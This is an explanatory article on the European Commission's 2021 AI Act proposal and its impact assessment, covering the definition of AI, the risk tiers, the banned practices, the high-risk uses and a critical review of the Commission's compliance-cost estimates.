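# The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for an AI Act and its impact assessment

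## What the Commission proposed and where it came from

On 21 April 2021 the European Commission, the executive arm of the European Union, proposed a regulation "laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence", known as the AI Act. It was the EU's first attempt at a general law on AI. Under the EU's ordinary legislative procedure, the Commission drafts a law, then the directly elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of national ministers, amend the draft and must agree on a single text. The 2021 proposal therefore had no legal force. Parliament and Council changed much of it before adopting the final Act in 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, but they kept its basic design: a short list of bans, heavy duties for a limited set of "high-risk" uses, light disclosure duties for some other systems, and no binding duties for the rest.

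The proposal opens with an explanatory memorandum giving the Commission's reasons. It then sets out recitals, which are numbered statements of purpose that guide interpretation, followed by articles and annexes, which contain the rules. A separate staff document, the impact assessment, compares the policy options. The Commission chose a regulation over a directive because a regulation applies directly in every member state, while a directive needs national laws to carry it out.

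### From ethics guidelines to a draft law

Preparatory work began in 2018, when the Commission set up a High-Level Expert Group on AI with 52 members. The group published its non-binding *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019, after revising them in response to more than 500 submissions. The guidelines listed seven requirements, including human oversight, technical robustness, transparency and non-discrimination. Over 350 organisations then tried out a checklist version. The Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* traces the mandatory requirements for high-risk systems to these guidelines and argues that many diligent companies already met them. The group had also asked for attention to environmental well-being, but the proposal includes this only as a subject for voluntary codes.

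Ursula von der Leyen made AI legislation a political commitment in 2019, in the guidelines for her term as Commission president. On 19 February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper, a consultation document setting out possible policies, which suggested binding rules for high-risk AI. The consultation ran until 14 June 2020 and drew 1,215 responses, including 406 from individuals, 352 from companies and business associations and 152 from academic and research institutions. According to the Commission's own summary, a large majority saw gaps in existing law or a need for new law, and most preferred rules graded by risk to blanket regulation. Respondents mostly asked for a narrow and precise definition of AI, and several warned against duplication and overregulation. Because respondents chose to take part, the figures indicate what interested parties wanted but are a poor measure of public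 opinion.

Parliament also put pressure on the Commission. In October 2020 it adopted resolutions on AI ethics, civil liability and intellectual property, and attached the full text of a draft regulation to the ethics resolution. Parliament cannot propose EU laws itself, but it can formally ask the Commission to do so, and von der Leyen had made a commitment on how the Commission would treat such requests. In the same month the European Council, made up of the heads of state or government, called for a clear determination of which AI applications should count as high-risk.

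### One law with two aims

The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power, and every proposal must name its legal basis. The main legal basis for this proposal is Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), which allows measures for the internal market, the area in which goods and services move freely between member states. The European Commission's *Regulation on a European approach for artificial intelligence* (2021), a draft that leaked shortly before publication, cites only Article 114. The published version adds Article 16, the treaty's data-protection clause, but only for specific rules on personal data, notably the restrictions on police use of remote biometric identification (identifying people at a distance, for example by comparing their faces with a database).

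Because the proposal rested on Article 114, the Commission had to show a problem for trade as well as a threat to fundamental rights. It pointed to some member states' plans to write their own AI rules, and reasoned that diverging national laws would split the market and leave companies unsure which rules applied to them. Common rules would let a compliant system circulate throughout the EU while protecting health, safety and rights. The proposal's four stated objectives combine these aims: safe systems that respect existing rights law, legal certainty for investors, better enforcement, and a single market for trustworthy AI.

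Under recital 1, member states could not restrict the development, marketing or use of AI systems "unless explicitly authorised by this Regulation". Lawyers call this maximum harmonisation, meaning that national rules can be neither weaker nor stricter than the EU's. EU law might therefore have prevented a country from adopting stricter rules on, say, emotion recognition in shops, even though the proposal itself required very little of such systems. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021), an early academic analysis, endorsed the idea of different rules for different levels of risk but counted maximum harmonisation among its serious concerns. The concern grows with the breadth of the definition of AI, because a broader definition increases the range of systems that member states may be unable to regulate themselves.

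### Who would have to comply

The proposal puts most duties on the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. It puts lighter duties on the user, which the 2021 text defines as the organisation or person using a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. The term covers a bank that uses AI to score loan applicants, for instance, but not the applicants. The final Act replaces "user" with "deployer".

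Article 2 covers providers who sell into the EU, wherever they are based, and users located in the EU. It also covers providers and users in other countries when their system's output is used in the EU. The Commission added this last group because a European company could otherwise send data to a contractor abroad, have a high-risk system process it there and bring back only the result, without the system ever entering the EU market. The proposal also applies to EU institutions.

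There are several exclusions:

- AI systems developed or used exclusively for military purposes fall outside the law. A system with both military and civilian uses stays inside it.
- Foreign public authorities and international organisations are exempt when they use AI under international agreements on law enforcement and judicial cooperation with the EU or its members.
- High-risk systems in cars, aircraft, trains, ships and some other vehicles are exempt from nearly everything, because older and more detailed sector laws govern those products. The Commission would have to take the AI requirements into account when it next wrote rules under those laws.

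The final Act widened the first exclusion to cover defence and national security, and added one for scientific research.

### What counted as AI

Article 3(1) defines an AI system by three conditions. It has to be software. Its developers have to have used at least one technique from a list in Annex I. And it has to be able, "for a given set of human-defined objectives", to produce outputs such as content, predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence its surroundings. Annex I groups the techniques under three letters:

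- (a) machine learning, including deep learning;
- (b) logic- and knowledge-based approaches, such as expert systems, which apply rules that people have written down;
- (c) "Statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, search and optimization methods."

Point (c) drew the most obvious objection, which was that it covers programs few people would call artificial intelligence. Read literally, it includes a program that fits a straight line through last year's sales figures to forecast next year's, because that program is software, uses a statistical approach, and produces a prediction for a purpose that a person has set.

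The European Commission wanted a definition "as technology neutral and future proof as possible". The annex was meant to provide legal certainty, and the Commission would be able to update its list as techniques changed. There is a good argument for a broad definition. Being refused a loan is just as bad for a person whether the bank used a simple scoring formula or a neural network, and a law that covered only the fashionable technique would encourage companies to switch to another. Breadth also placed little burden on most companies under this proposal, because the serious duties depended on what a system was for. The sales forecast would have met the definition but faced no obligations. However, a list of techniques is an odd way to achieve technology neutrality, and the broad reading had drawbacks in the few areas where duties applied and in how much room it left for national law.

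Governments criticised the definition of AI as both too broad and too narrow. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a working paper that sets Italy's comments beside the Commission's articles, includes a suggestion to narrow the definition to software "based on machine learning or self-running algorithms". Italy also thought the word "software" too narrow, since a specialised chip can carry out biometric recognition purely in hardware. A month later, the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text* (2021) added a condition that the system itself infer how to reach its objectives, through learning, reasoning or modelling. This was meant to exclude traditional software that is not normally considered AI.

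The final Act went further in that direction. It dropped the list of techniques and refers to a "machine-based system", which addresses Italy's point about hardware. The core of the definition is now that the system infers from its input how to generate its outputs. A recital excludes systems that only execute rules written by people. In guidelines of February 2025, the Commission also excluded simple statistical prediction, giving up much of what point (c) had covered. *Truly Risk Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has a section criticizing the final Act's "overly broad AI definition".

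### The pyramid of risk

Most summaries of the proposal present it as a four-tier pyramid. The base represents the great majority of AI systems, which the proposal would not regulate, and the rules get stricter towards the top.

| Tier | Consequence under the proposal | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Ban | Social scoring of citizens by governments |
| High risk | Mandatory requirements and a check before sale | Software that sorts CVs for recruiters |
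| Limited risk | Duty to tell people that AI is involved | A chatbot |
| Minimal risk | No new duties; voluntary codes | A spam filter |

The articles name only one class by its level of risk, "high-risk AI systems", while in the explanatory memorandum the European Commission distinguished three levels: unacceptable risk, high risk, and "low or minimal risk". The earliest published four-tier version appears to be the Commission's press release of the same day, *Europe fit for the Digital Age* (2021), which splits the lowest level into "limited" and "minimal". Euronews (2021) also described a "pyramidal scheme" with four categories that day. As *Tools for Navigating the EU AI Act* (2024) recounts, Commission staff also showed a four-colour pyramid slide at workshops, though the Commission does not seem to have published it on its website. The slide closely resembled an earlier model that ranked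 algorithms by how much harm they could do, made by Germany's Data Ethics Commission, a government advisory body. The European Commission's slide also conveyed that most AI sits near the bottom, so the law would not stifle innovation.

The labels for the risk tiers varied. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Pyramid of risks* (November 2021) uses "low or minimal risk" for the lowest of four tiers, whereas the Commission had used the phrase for the lowest two together.

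The picture also wrongly suggests that each system belongs to exactly one tier. Under Article 52(4), the disclosure duties apply in addition to the high-risk requirements. For example, a chatbot that interviews job applicants is high-risk because Annex III (the list of stand-alone high-risk uses) includes evaluating candidates in interviews, and its provider must also make sure that applicants know they are talking to a machine. "Limited risk" therefore works better as a name for a set of extra duties than for a class of systems. In *Rebuilding the pyramid*, Gil Gasiola argues that the pyramid fails to classify systems comprehensively and offers a series of yes-or-no questions instead, which is closer to how a lawyer would have to read the articles.

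### The lower tiers: disclosure and voluntary codes

Article 52 contains the disclosure duties, which the Commission proposed because it was concerned about manipulation. Disclosure was meant to let people make an informed choice or walk away.

Providers of chatbots and other systems that interact with people must design them so that people learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious from the context. The duty does not apply to systems that the law authorises for detecting or prosecuting crime, unless the public uses them to report offences.

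Emotion recognition systems infer people's feelings from data about their bodies, and biometric categorisation systems use such data to sort people into groups, such as by age or sex. The user of either system must inform the people exposed to it. Biometric categorisation that the law permits for detecting crime is exempt.

Users who create deepfakes, meaning generated or manipulated images, audio or video that resemble real people, places or events and could pass as authentic, must disclose that the content is artificial. The rule has exceptions for law enforcement and for freedom of expression, the arts and the sciences, with safeguards for other people's rights.

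The deepfake rule had two large gaps. Because the definition of "user" excluded personal, non-professional activity, a private individual who posted a fake video for amusement would have had no duty to label it. The rule also did not mention text, an omission that mattered little in April 2021 but a great deal after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The final Act moves part of the burden to the companies best placed to carry it, by requiring providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form.

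Under Article 69, the Commission and member states would encourage providers of AI systems that are not high-risk to apply the high-risk requirements voluntarily, through codes of conduct that companies or their associations could write. The codes could also include commitments the law did not require, such as environmental sustainability, accessibility for people with disabilities, stakeholder participation in design, and diversity in development teams. The Commission estimated that following a code would cost at most as much as compliance for a high-risk system, and probably less. Companies would face no penalty for ignoring the codes, and the proposal gave them little reason to join beyond the hope that customers would trust them more.

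### How EU product-safety law works

The Commission based the high-risk tier on the New Legislative Framework, which the EU already used for products such as machinery, lifts, medical devices and toys. Under this framework, the law contains only *essential requirements*, which are broad statements of the result a product has to achieve. For example, a toy for small children must not have parts that could choke them. At the Commission's request, European standards bodies then write *harmonised standards* that supply the technical detail, such as the size of the cylinder used to test whether a part is too small. A manufacturer that follows the standard is legally presumed to comply, but it may instead show in some other way that the toy is safe. Before sale, the product must undergo a *conformity assessment*, which checks that it meets the requirements. Depending on the product, the manufacturer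 does this itself or has to use a *notified body*, an independent organisation designated by a member state. A toymaker can do its own check if its product follows standards that cover all the requirements, and otherwise needs a notified body. The manufacturer then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the *CE mark* on the product, which can then be sold throughout the EU. Public authorities do not normally approve products before sale. Instead, they conduct *market surveillance*, in which they inspect products already on sale, ask for the manufacturer's documents, and can order a dangerous product off the market.

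## How the impact assessment compared the options and counted the costs

Product-safety law was one of several models open to the Commission. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) compared five options and explained why staff preferred a single law for high-risk AI.

The impact assessment started from six problems. AI could endanger people's safety and violate their fundamental rights, and authorities found it hard to check whether AI systems obeyed existing law. Companies were unsure which rules applied to them. Distrust slowed the adoption of AI, and national governments might respond with laws that split the single market. The proposal's four objectives follow from these problems.

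Commission staff compared each option with a baseline in which the EU passed no new law on AI. For the cost estimates, they also assumed that no member state would pass one, although they expected some to do so. If member states would otherwise have passed differing laws, this assumption overstates the extra cost of an EU law, because the Commission thought that such national laws could cost companies as much or more.

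### The five options

- Option 1 was a voluntary EU label. Companies could choose to meet a set of requirements and advertise the fact, and would face penalties for claiming the label falsely.
- Option 2 was a series of separate laws, each dealing with one sector or one problem, such as deepfakes.
- Option 3 was one law with mandatory requirements for high-risk AI in every sector.
- Option 3+ added voluntary codes of conduct for all other AI.
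- Option 4 applied the mandatory requirements to all AI, whatever the risk.

Options 2 to 4 all included the same bans, so the comparison could not show whether the Commission had chosen those bans well.

Staff rated the options on four criteria. Effectiveness meant progress towards the four objectives, efficiency meant benefits relative to costs, coherence meant fit with other EU policies, and proportionality meant doing no more than necessary. The table shows their ratings, with effectiveness split by objective.

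| | 1: label | 2: separate laws | 3: high-risk law | 3+: with codes | 4: all AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and rights | no better than baseline | partly better | better | better | much better |
| Legal certainty | no better than baseline | partly better | better | better | better |
| Enforcement | no better than baseline | partly better | better | better | much better |
| Single market | partly better | partly better | better | much better | better |
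| Cost-effective | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Coherent | partly | partly | fully | fully | fully |
| Proportionate | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

Option 1 scored badly because the makers of the riskiest systems might never apply for the label. The European Commission acknowledged that Option 2's rules, each written for one use, would probably control that use's risks better than general rules could. But each law would come only after concerns had emerged, and people would have no protection from uses that no law yet covered.

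Option 4 received the highest ratings for safety, rights and enforcement. The Commission rejected it because compliance would cost as much per system as under option 3 but would be required for far more systems. Many of the additional systems, such as industrial software, did not depend on public trust and so would gain little from the rules. The Commission also feared that the burden would discourage low-risk tools that help protect rights, such as software for detecting bias.

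That left options 3 and 3+, whose ratings differ only for the single market. The Commission expected the voluntary codes to increase trust, but admitted that it did not know how many companies would adopt them. This is weak evidence for a higher rating, although voluntary codes could not do much harm.

Business and public authorities supported limiting the mandatory rules to high-risk AI, according to the European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021), while citizens and civil society were more likely to object. Commission staff wrote that "risks to individuals in reality are not binary", yet the only binding duties that options 3 and 3+ placed on other AI were disclosure rules for chatbots and deepfakes, while option 4 applied the full requirements to all AI. This large gap made option 4 easy to reject, which did not help the objectors.

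### How the Commission reached €100–500 million

The cost figures come from a study that the Commission ordered from CEPS, a Brussels think tank, and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone, though the Commission used only some of the results. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, divided each requirement into tasks, estimated how long each task would take, and multiplied the time by an hourly wage of €32. They added the cost of any staff or services that a company would have to pay for separately. Work on training data, for example, would take about 86 hours and cost €2,763 per system.

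| Requirement | Study's estimate per system | Commission's treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 | counted |
| Documentation and record-keeping | €4,390 | counted |
| Information for users | €3,627 | counted |
| Human oversight | €7,764 | listed separately, as a running cost for the user |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 | left out, because a competent company would do this work anyway |
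| Total | €29,277 | €10,780 counted |

From there the European Commission reached its total in five steps:

1. It rounded €10,780 down to about €10,000 per system.
2. It cut this by roughly a third, to €6,000–7,000, for other work that companies would do without a law.
3. It compared the result with an assumed average development cost of €170,000 and called it 4–5%. The correct figure is 3.5–4.1%.
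4. It applied 4–5% to €65 billion, the high forecast for AI investment in the EU in 2025, and arrived at about €3 billion if the law covered all AI.
5. It assumed that 5–15% of systems would be high-risk. That share of €3 billion is €150–450 million, which the Commission published as €100–500 million.

Correcting the percentage in step 3 would give a total of about €115–400 million, which is still within the published range. The arithmetic is therefore sound enough, but the inputs are more doubtful.

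The cost estimate depends most on the share of AI systems classed as high-risk, and the Commission had no count of systems on which to base that share. It reasoned that high-risk status would apply only in exceptional circumstances, and that "one could estimate" a share of no more than 5–15%. Each additional ten percentage points would add about €300 million a year. Renda and colleagues assumed 10% and wrote that the true share was unknown, since it depended on the final list of high-risk uses and on how companies responded. Some companies told them they might avoid regulated uses altogether, which would reduce compliance costs but keep useful products as well as harmful ones off the market.

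The one-third cut is also weak. It closely matches the study's 36% discount for 2025. The researchers reached that figure by assuming that companies already did at most half of the required work, and that less data-intensive sectors would gradually catch up with the IT industry. They applied the discount to all five requirements. The Commission first removed robustness and accuracy, because it assumed companies would do that work anyway, and then took a third off the rest, so it probably discounted some of the same work twice. Without the one-third cut, the total would be about €200–620 million.

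Most experts at a workshop held for the study thought €32 an hour was too low for AI specialists. The cost of the three requirements that the Commission counted is all staff time, so doubling the wage would double it.

The total excludes human oversight, which the Commission estimated at €5,000–8,000 a year for each user that needed it, or about a tenth of one employee's time. If 100 employers bought the same recruitment tool and each had to supervise it, they would together spend €500,000–800,000 a year. The Commission was right to separate this from the provider's costs, but a reader who sees only the headline figure will miss it.

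### The cost of checking compliance

The European Commission estimated that verification, or proving that a system meets the requirements, would cost about another €100 million. It counted only systems that needed an outside check, namely AI safety components in products that already underwent one and remote biometric identification systems in public places. It added nothing for other high-risk systems, whose providers would check their own work. It assumed an outside check would cost €3,000–7,500 per system, or about 2–5% of the development cost, and applied that percentage to 5% of the €65 billion.

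Renda and colleagues reached a much higher figure, about €1.5 billion. They assumed that every high-risk system would undergo a full outside examination costing €16,800–23,000, which came to €727 million in 2025, and added their upper estimate of €726 million for the five requirements. Part of the difference arises because the Commission let most providers assess themselves, and so counted outside checks for 5% of AI investment, while the study counted 10%. The larger part comes from the Commission's lower fee, which the study gives for a different procedure. In that procedure, a notified body first audits the company's whole quality management system, meaning its written procedures for controlling design, testing and data. It then only has to review the documents for each product. The study estimated that the audit would cost up to €65,100. The Commission priced the audit at €1,000–2,000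 per day but did not say how many days it would take.

Public authorities would need between one and 25 full-time staff in each member state, and about ten more at EU level. The Commission noted for comparison that data-protection authorities usually employed 20 to 60 people in small member states and 150 to 250 in large ones.

### What the Regulatory Scrutiny Board objected to

Before a proposal goes ahead, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, a body within the Commission, reviews the draft impact assessment. It discussed this draft on 16 December 2020 and gave a negative opinion, which required the department in charge to revise the draft and submit it again. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board (2021) found three main faults:

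- The draft did not explain how the law would fit with other AI initiatives, especially planned rules on liability for damage.
- It described the legal form of the options but said too little about their content, left some options out, and did not explain why it had discarded others. The Board wanted firm reasons for the bans, the high-risk list and the obligations.
- It did not show how large the costs would be for the systems that the law would regulate, or whether fixed costs might keep small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) out of the market.

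The department resubmitted the draft in February 2021, and the Board's second opinion, published under a cover page dated 22 March, was positive. The Board saw "significant improvements", and the final version includes a table of discarded alternatives, among them wider bans and other methods of enforcement. But the Board still objected that the draft did not justify its cost levels or give their sources, and it asked for a detailed account of where and why they differed from the supporting study.

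The published assessment names the study and outlines the method, but it is inconsistent about small companies. The European Commission first concluded that the requirements "would not create a barrier to market entry for SMEs". A page later it wrote that support measures would not fully offset the costs, and that whether some SMEs stayed out of certain markets would depend on competition and the technology. The later statement fits the Commission's own figures better. They put a cost of €6,000–7,000 at about 4% of what an average SME adds to the economy in a year, and 9–10% for a company with fewer than ten employees.

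Tables attached to the Regulatory Scrutiny Board's opinion also show that the Commission did not put a monetary value on any of the law's benefits. The draft assessment listed reduced risks to safety and rights, and more beneficial applications, as "not quantifiable". It listed higher trust, legal certainty and wider use of AI as "not directly quantifiable", meaning that someone could in theory calculate them with much more data or many more assumptions. A footnote in the published assessment cites €294.9 billion of additional GDP by 2030, but that figure comes from a separate European Parliamentary Research Service study of a common EU framework on AI ethics and does not measure the effect of this proposal.

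The Commission called option 3+ cost-effective and option 4 not, but without figures for the benefits, it was comparing costs in euros with its own judgement of how much good the rules would do. It is reasonable, though, not to put a price on freedom from discrimination.

### The dispute over €30 billion

In July 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank belonging to ITIF, an American technology-policy institute, described the proposal as the world's most restrictive regulation of AI. It estimated that the law would cost the European economy more than €30 billion by 2025. The press reported the figure, and *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (CEPS, 2021) gave the study team's reply that September.

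The Center had taken a figure of 17% from the study, which is €29,277 as a share of €170,000. CEPS inferred that the Center had then multiplied this by the highest forecast of all AI investment in the EU from 2021 to 2025. This is consistent with the Center's total, since 17% of the forecast €182 billion is €31 billion. CEPS correctly objected that most of the duties applied only to high-risk systems and that companies already did some of the required work. Comparing the €30 billion with the Commission's estimate for 2025 alone is also misleading, because the €30 billion covers five years, starting before the law could have taken effect. With the study's own assumptions of 10% coverage and existing good practice, the five-year cost falls to about €2.4 billion.

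The Center also claimed that about 35% of the economy fell into the high-risk category, a figure it reached by counting whole sectors such as education and finance. CEPS answered that the proposal listed particular uses within those sectors. In education, for instance, it covered systems that assess students or decide who is admitted, but not timetabling programs.

CEPS was less convincing on small businesses. The Center had written that a small company could face costs of up to €400,000 for one high-risk product that required a quality management system. CEPS replied that its estimate was €193,000–330,000 to set up a new system, plus €71,400 a year to maintain it. But Renda and colleagues had themselves added these up for a company with 100 employees and no existing system, and reached €264,400–401,450 for the first year. The Center's figure was a fair statement of the worst case but not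 a typical cost, because the study's sum included audits by a notified body, which most high-risk providers would not need.

The most serious gap in the Commission's own estimate is that it included no cost for setting up a quality management system. The proposal required one from every provider of high-risk AI, and the final Act keeps this duty in Article 17, as *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) sets out. The Commission assumed that companies whose products already underwent outside checks had such systems, and that nobody would buy remote biometric identification from a supplier without one. These assumptions do not cover a start-up that makes software for sorting CVs, which would assess its own product but still need a quality management system.

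Excluding outside audits, the study's figures for setting up a system and training staff come to about €82,000–162,000 for a company with 100 employees. Running the system would take one more full-time employee, at €62,400 a year. These numbers are rough because they rest largely on the experience of one expert at the electronics company Philips, though six of the 11 people who answered a survey at the study's workshop considered them the most realistic. A company that already had a system could adapt it and retrain staff for about €6,500, and one with several products could spread the cost across them. Even so, if 1,000 companies of this size had to start from scratch, they would spend €82–162 million on set-up and training alone, close to the lower end of the Commission's estimate for all high-risk AI in 2025.

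Axel Voss, a member of the Parliament, asked for Parliament's own specialists to produce a substitute assessment in *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act* (2022). He was right that the hourly wage looked low and that the estimates left out outside legal advice, which the study had excluded because it varied so much between companies. He was wrong to say that a quality management system cost "at least" €400,000, which was the top of the study's range, and he repeated the 35% figure. Voss also asked why the Commission had not counted the investments that small companies would abandon because of compliance costs. The UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* makes a similar criticism, that a total for compliance costs does not show how far companies would pass those costs on to consumers or how the rules would affect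 trust.

The estimate depended partly on harmonised standards, which the Commission expected in 2021 to spare small companies the work of devising their own methods. In its 2025 proposal to amend the final Act, the Digital Omnibus on AI, the Commission reported that standards for high-risk systems were still missing and that member states were late in designating authorities and assessment bodies. It warned that these delays "risk significantly increasing the compliance costs". It proposed to tie the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards or other support, and planned guidelines on a simpler quality management system for smaller firms. Parliament adopted its position on the amendments on 16 June 2026, and the Council of the EU (2026) expected to approve that text.

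## Which uses were banned or high-risk, and why general-purpose AI was missing

The cost estimates depended on how many systems the strict rules would cover. Article 5 banned four practices, and Article 6 defined high-risk AI. Both were based mainly on what a system was for, so the proposal had no separate rules for models without a particular purpose.

### Manipulation that harms people

The first two bans deal with manipulation. Article 5(1)(a) covers AI that influences people through subliminal techniques, which they cannot consciously perceive. Article 5(1)(b) covers AI that exploits the vulnerabilities of a particular group, but only those due to age or to a physical or mental disability. Both bans apply only if the system is intended to materially distort people's behaviour and the distortion causes, or is likely to cause, physical or psychological harm. An app that tricked adults into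 overspending would fall outside both bans if they lost only money.

Gross (2021), in *AI Act proposal*, a Commission presentation to national officials in the Council, gave the example of a video game whose design reacts to players in real time and keeps them playing until they suffer from anxiety and lack of sleep. Another example was a children's app with gambling-like rewards that make children dependent on it. An intention to distort behaviour for commercial reasons was enough, even if the company did not intend harm. Gross described the bans as "deliberately narrow", to keep them proportionate and avoid hindering innovation.

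Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius thought the bans on manipulative AI systems were so narrow that they might have little practical effect. Harm from a manipulative system can build up over months without any single event serious enough to prove a breach. EU consumer law already prohibited many similar practices. A company could also sell a system that its customers configure for themselves, and deny that it had intended any manipulation. ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that works on AI policy, similarly wrote in *AIA in-depth #2* that the ban reached only "a very rare and narrow set of practices".

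Gross read the bans more broadly, as covering harm that is cumulative or affects many people at once. On this reading, the bans would add to consumer law, which mainly protects people's economic interests. But Article 5 does not mention cumulative harm, so a company could have disputed this reading in court. Nor does it deal with the seller of a configurable system.

The European Commission had also considered banning the manipulative targeting of voters and consumers. It decided against a ban because data-protection and consumer law already covered much of the problem, and its proposed Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, would cover more of it.

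### Social scoring by public authorities

Article 5(1)(c) bans public authorities, and anyone acting for them, from using AI to rate people's trustworthiness over time based on their social behaviour or personality. The ban applies only if the score leads to people being treated worse in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from, or to treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to what they did.

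Gross gave the example of a tax authority that picks people for fraud inspections partly based on details of their private lives on social networks. In another example, a benefits office suspects people of housing-benefit fraud mainly because they used little water in certain months. Public debate about social scoring often centred on China, but the European Commission also cited systems in Denmark and the Netherlands.

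Gross justified the limit to public authorities by pointing to their power and their monopoly over certain services that people cannot avoid using. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius replied that companies also control essential services, such as telecommunications and transport, and that losing access to them can be just as serious. They also expected disputes over what it means for a score to "lead to" bad treatment. The seller would blame the authority, and the authority would answer that the score was only one factor in its decision. On Gross's reading, the score did not have to be the only cause, which would have weakened that defence.

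The Council of the EU extended the ban to private companies in its compromise text of November 2021, and the final Act does the same.

### Live facial recognition by the police

Article 5(1)(d) restricts remote biometric identification, of which facial recognition is the best-known form. It bans such systems only when police or other law-enforcement bodies use them in real time in a physical place open to the public. There are three exceptions:

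- searching for specific potential victims of crime, such as a missing child;
- preventing a terrorist attack, or a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety;
- finding, identifying or prosecuting someone suspected of one of 32 types of crime on the European Arrest Warrant list, if it carries a maximum sentence of at least three years.

A judge or an independent administrative authority would have to authorise each use in advance. In an emergency, police could start without authorisation and apply for it during or after the search. The exceptions would also apply only where national law allowed them, so a member state could refuse some or all of them.

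Other uses of the same technology were high-risk but allowed. Gross mentioned Brøndby, a Danish football club that scans faces outside its stadium to find people barred from matches, and police who search recorded footage after a riot. The club's use fell outside the ban because the club is not a law-enforcement body, and the police's use did because the search is not live.

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius pointed out that the ban covered use but not sale, so a European company could still sell foreign governments a system that police in the EU could not lawfully use. They also found it unclear what a judge would be authorising, since an "individual use" might mean a search for one child or for everyone on a list of missing children.

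The strongest official criticism came from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data-protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions. Their *Joint Opinion 5/2021*, adopted on 18 June 2021, called for a general ban on automated recognition of human features in public places, by anyone and for any purpose, including recognition of people's faces, gait, voice and typing. The heads of the two bodies argued that remote identification in such places "means the end of anonymity", in a statement quoted in *EDPS and EDPB's Joint Opinion on European Commission AI Act Proposals*.

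Civil-society groups also objected to the exceptions. Liberties, a network of civil-liberties organisations, welcomed Article 5 but thought the biometric ban had too many exceptions. Drozdiak reported in *Facial recognition, other 'risky' AI set for constraints in European Union* that European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital-rights groups, had warned of public-security loopholes.

The European Commission had considered a complete ban but rejected it because police could not have used the technology even against an imminent terrorist threat. It had also rejected having no special restrictions, because that would have left too much room for abuse. In the White Paper consultation, 28% of respondents wanted a general ban in public spaces, and 29.2% wanted specific EU guidelines or legislation before anyone used such systems there.

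The exceptions are narrowly worded, but using them at short notice requires cameras and software that are already in place. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius noted that the same equipment could later be used for other purposes. The best argument for the wider ban is that the authorisation rules would control individual searches but would not stop a country from building the means of mass surveillance.

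### The bans that the Commission rejected

Before the proposal came out, EDRi and more than 60 other organisations asked in an open letter for further bans on predictive policing, individual risk assessments in criminal law, and the use of AI in migration control and in allocating social-security benefits. The European Commission considered these bans but preferred safeguards. It reasoned that such systems could be useful if they were accurate, transparent and non-discriminatory and had proper human oversight. It thought they might, for example, help authorities distribute scarce resources and even reduce discrimination by human officials.

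This reasoning works if the main danger is a faulty system, but some people object to the use itself. Even an accurate prediction that someone will commit a crime can lead police to treat that person as a suspect before any offence, so better data would not resolve the objection.

The data-protection authorities wanted the law to go further too. According to *EDPB/EDPS Joint Opinion on Commission’s AI Proposal*, a summary in the European criminal law journal eucrim, they recommended banning intrusive forms of AI, including some intended for police, which the proposal only classed as high-risk. They also supported a ban on using biometrics to sort people by ethnicity, gender, or political or sexual orientation.

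On 30 November 2021, EDRi and more than 100 other organisations published a joint statement calling for full bans on social scoring and on remote biometric identification in public places. It also called for bans on emotion recognition, predictive policing and certain uses of AI in migration. Other organisations signed later, so published counts of signatories differ.

The final Act includes some of what the critics asked for. It bans predicting crime solely from a person's profile or personality, emotion recognition at work and in schools, and biometric categorisation that infers traits such as political opinions or sexual orientation. It still allows police to use live biometric identification in listed cases.

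### Two routes to high-risk status

A system could be high-risk because of the product it belonged to or because of its use.

Article 6(1) covers products under existing EU safety laws. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the safety law requires an outside body to check the product before sale. For instance, software that looks for tumours in scans can itself be a medical device. If the manufacturer may check a device without an outside body, the AI in it is not high-risk under this rule.

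Article 6(2) covers the uses in Annex III. The annex has eight areas and lists 21 uses within them.

| Area | Listed uses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric identification and categorisation | 1 | Identifying people in live or recorded video |
| Critical infrastructure | 1 | Safety components in the gas supply |
| Education and training | 2 | Deciding who is admitted to a university |
| Employment | 2 | Filtering job applications |
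| Essential services and benefits | 3 | Assessing people's creditworthiness |
| Law enforcement | 7 | Estimating whether someone will reoffend |
| Migration, asylum and border control | 4 | Helping officials to examine asylum claims |
| Justice and democratic processes | 1 | Helping judges to research and apply the law |

Police and border authorities account for 11 of the 21 high-risk uses in the annex. Listing a use did not make it lawful. For example, the annex includes police lie detectors, but the Commission explained in recital 41 that other EU or national law could still forbid them.

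### How the Commission chose the uses

Commission staff began with 132 examples of AI use from a draft report by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and added others from Parliament, the public consultation and other sources. The European Commission then assessed them against criteria that later became part of Article 7. These included:

- how widely people use the system, and whether it has already caused harm;
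- how severe the harm could be, and how many people it could affect;
- whether people depend on the outcome and cannot opt out;
- whether they are in a weak position compared with the user of the system;
- whether the outcome is easy to reverse;
- whether existing law already prevents the harm or offers a remedy.

CV-sorting software is risky on most of these counts. It can affect thousands of applicants, who are in a much weaker position than the employer and cannot opt out if they want the job. A rejected applicant may never find out why, let alone get the decision reversed.

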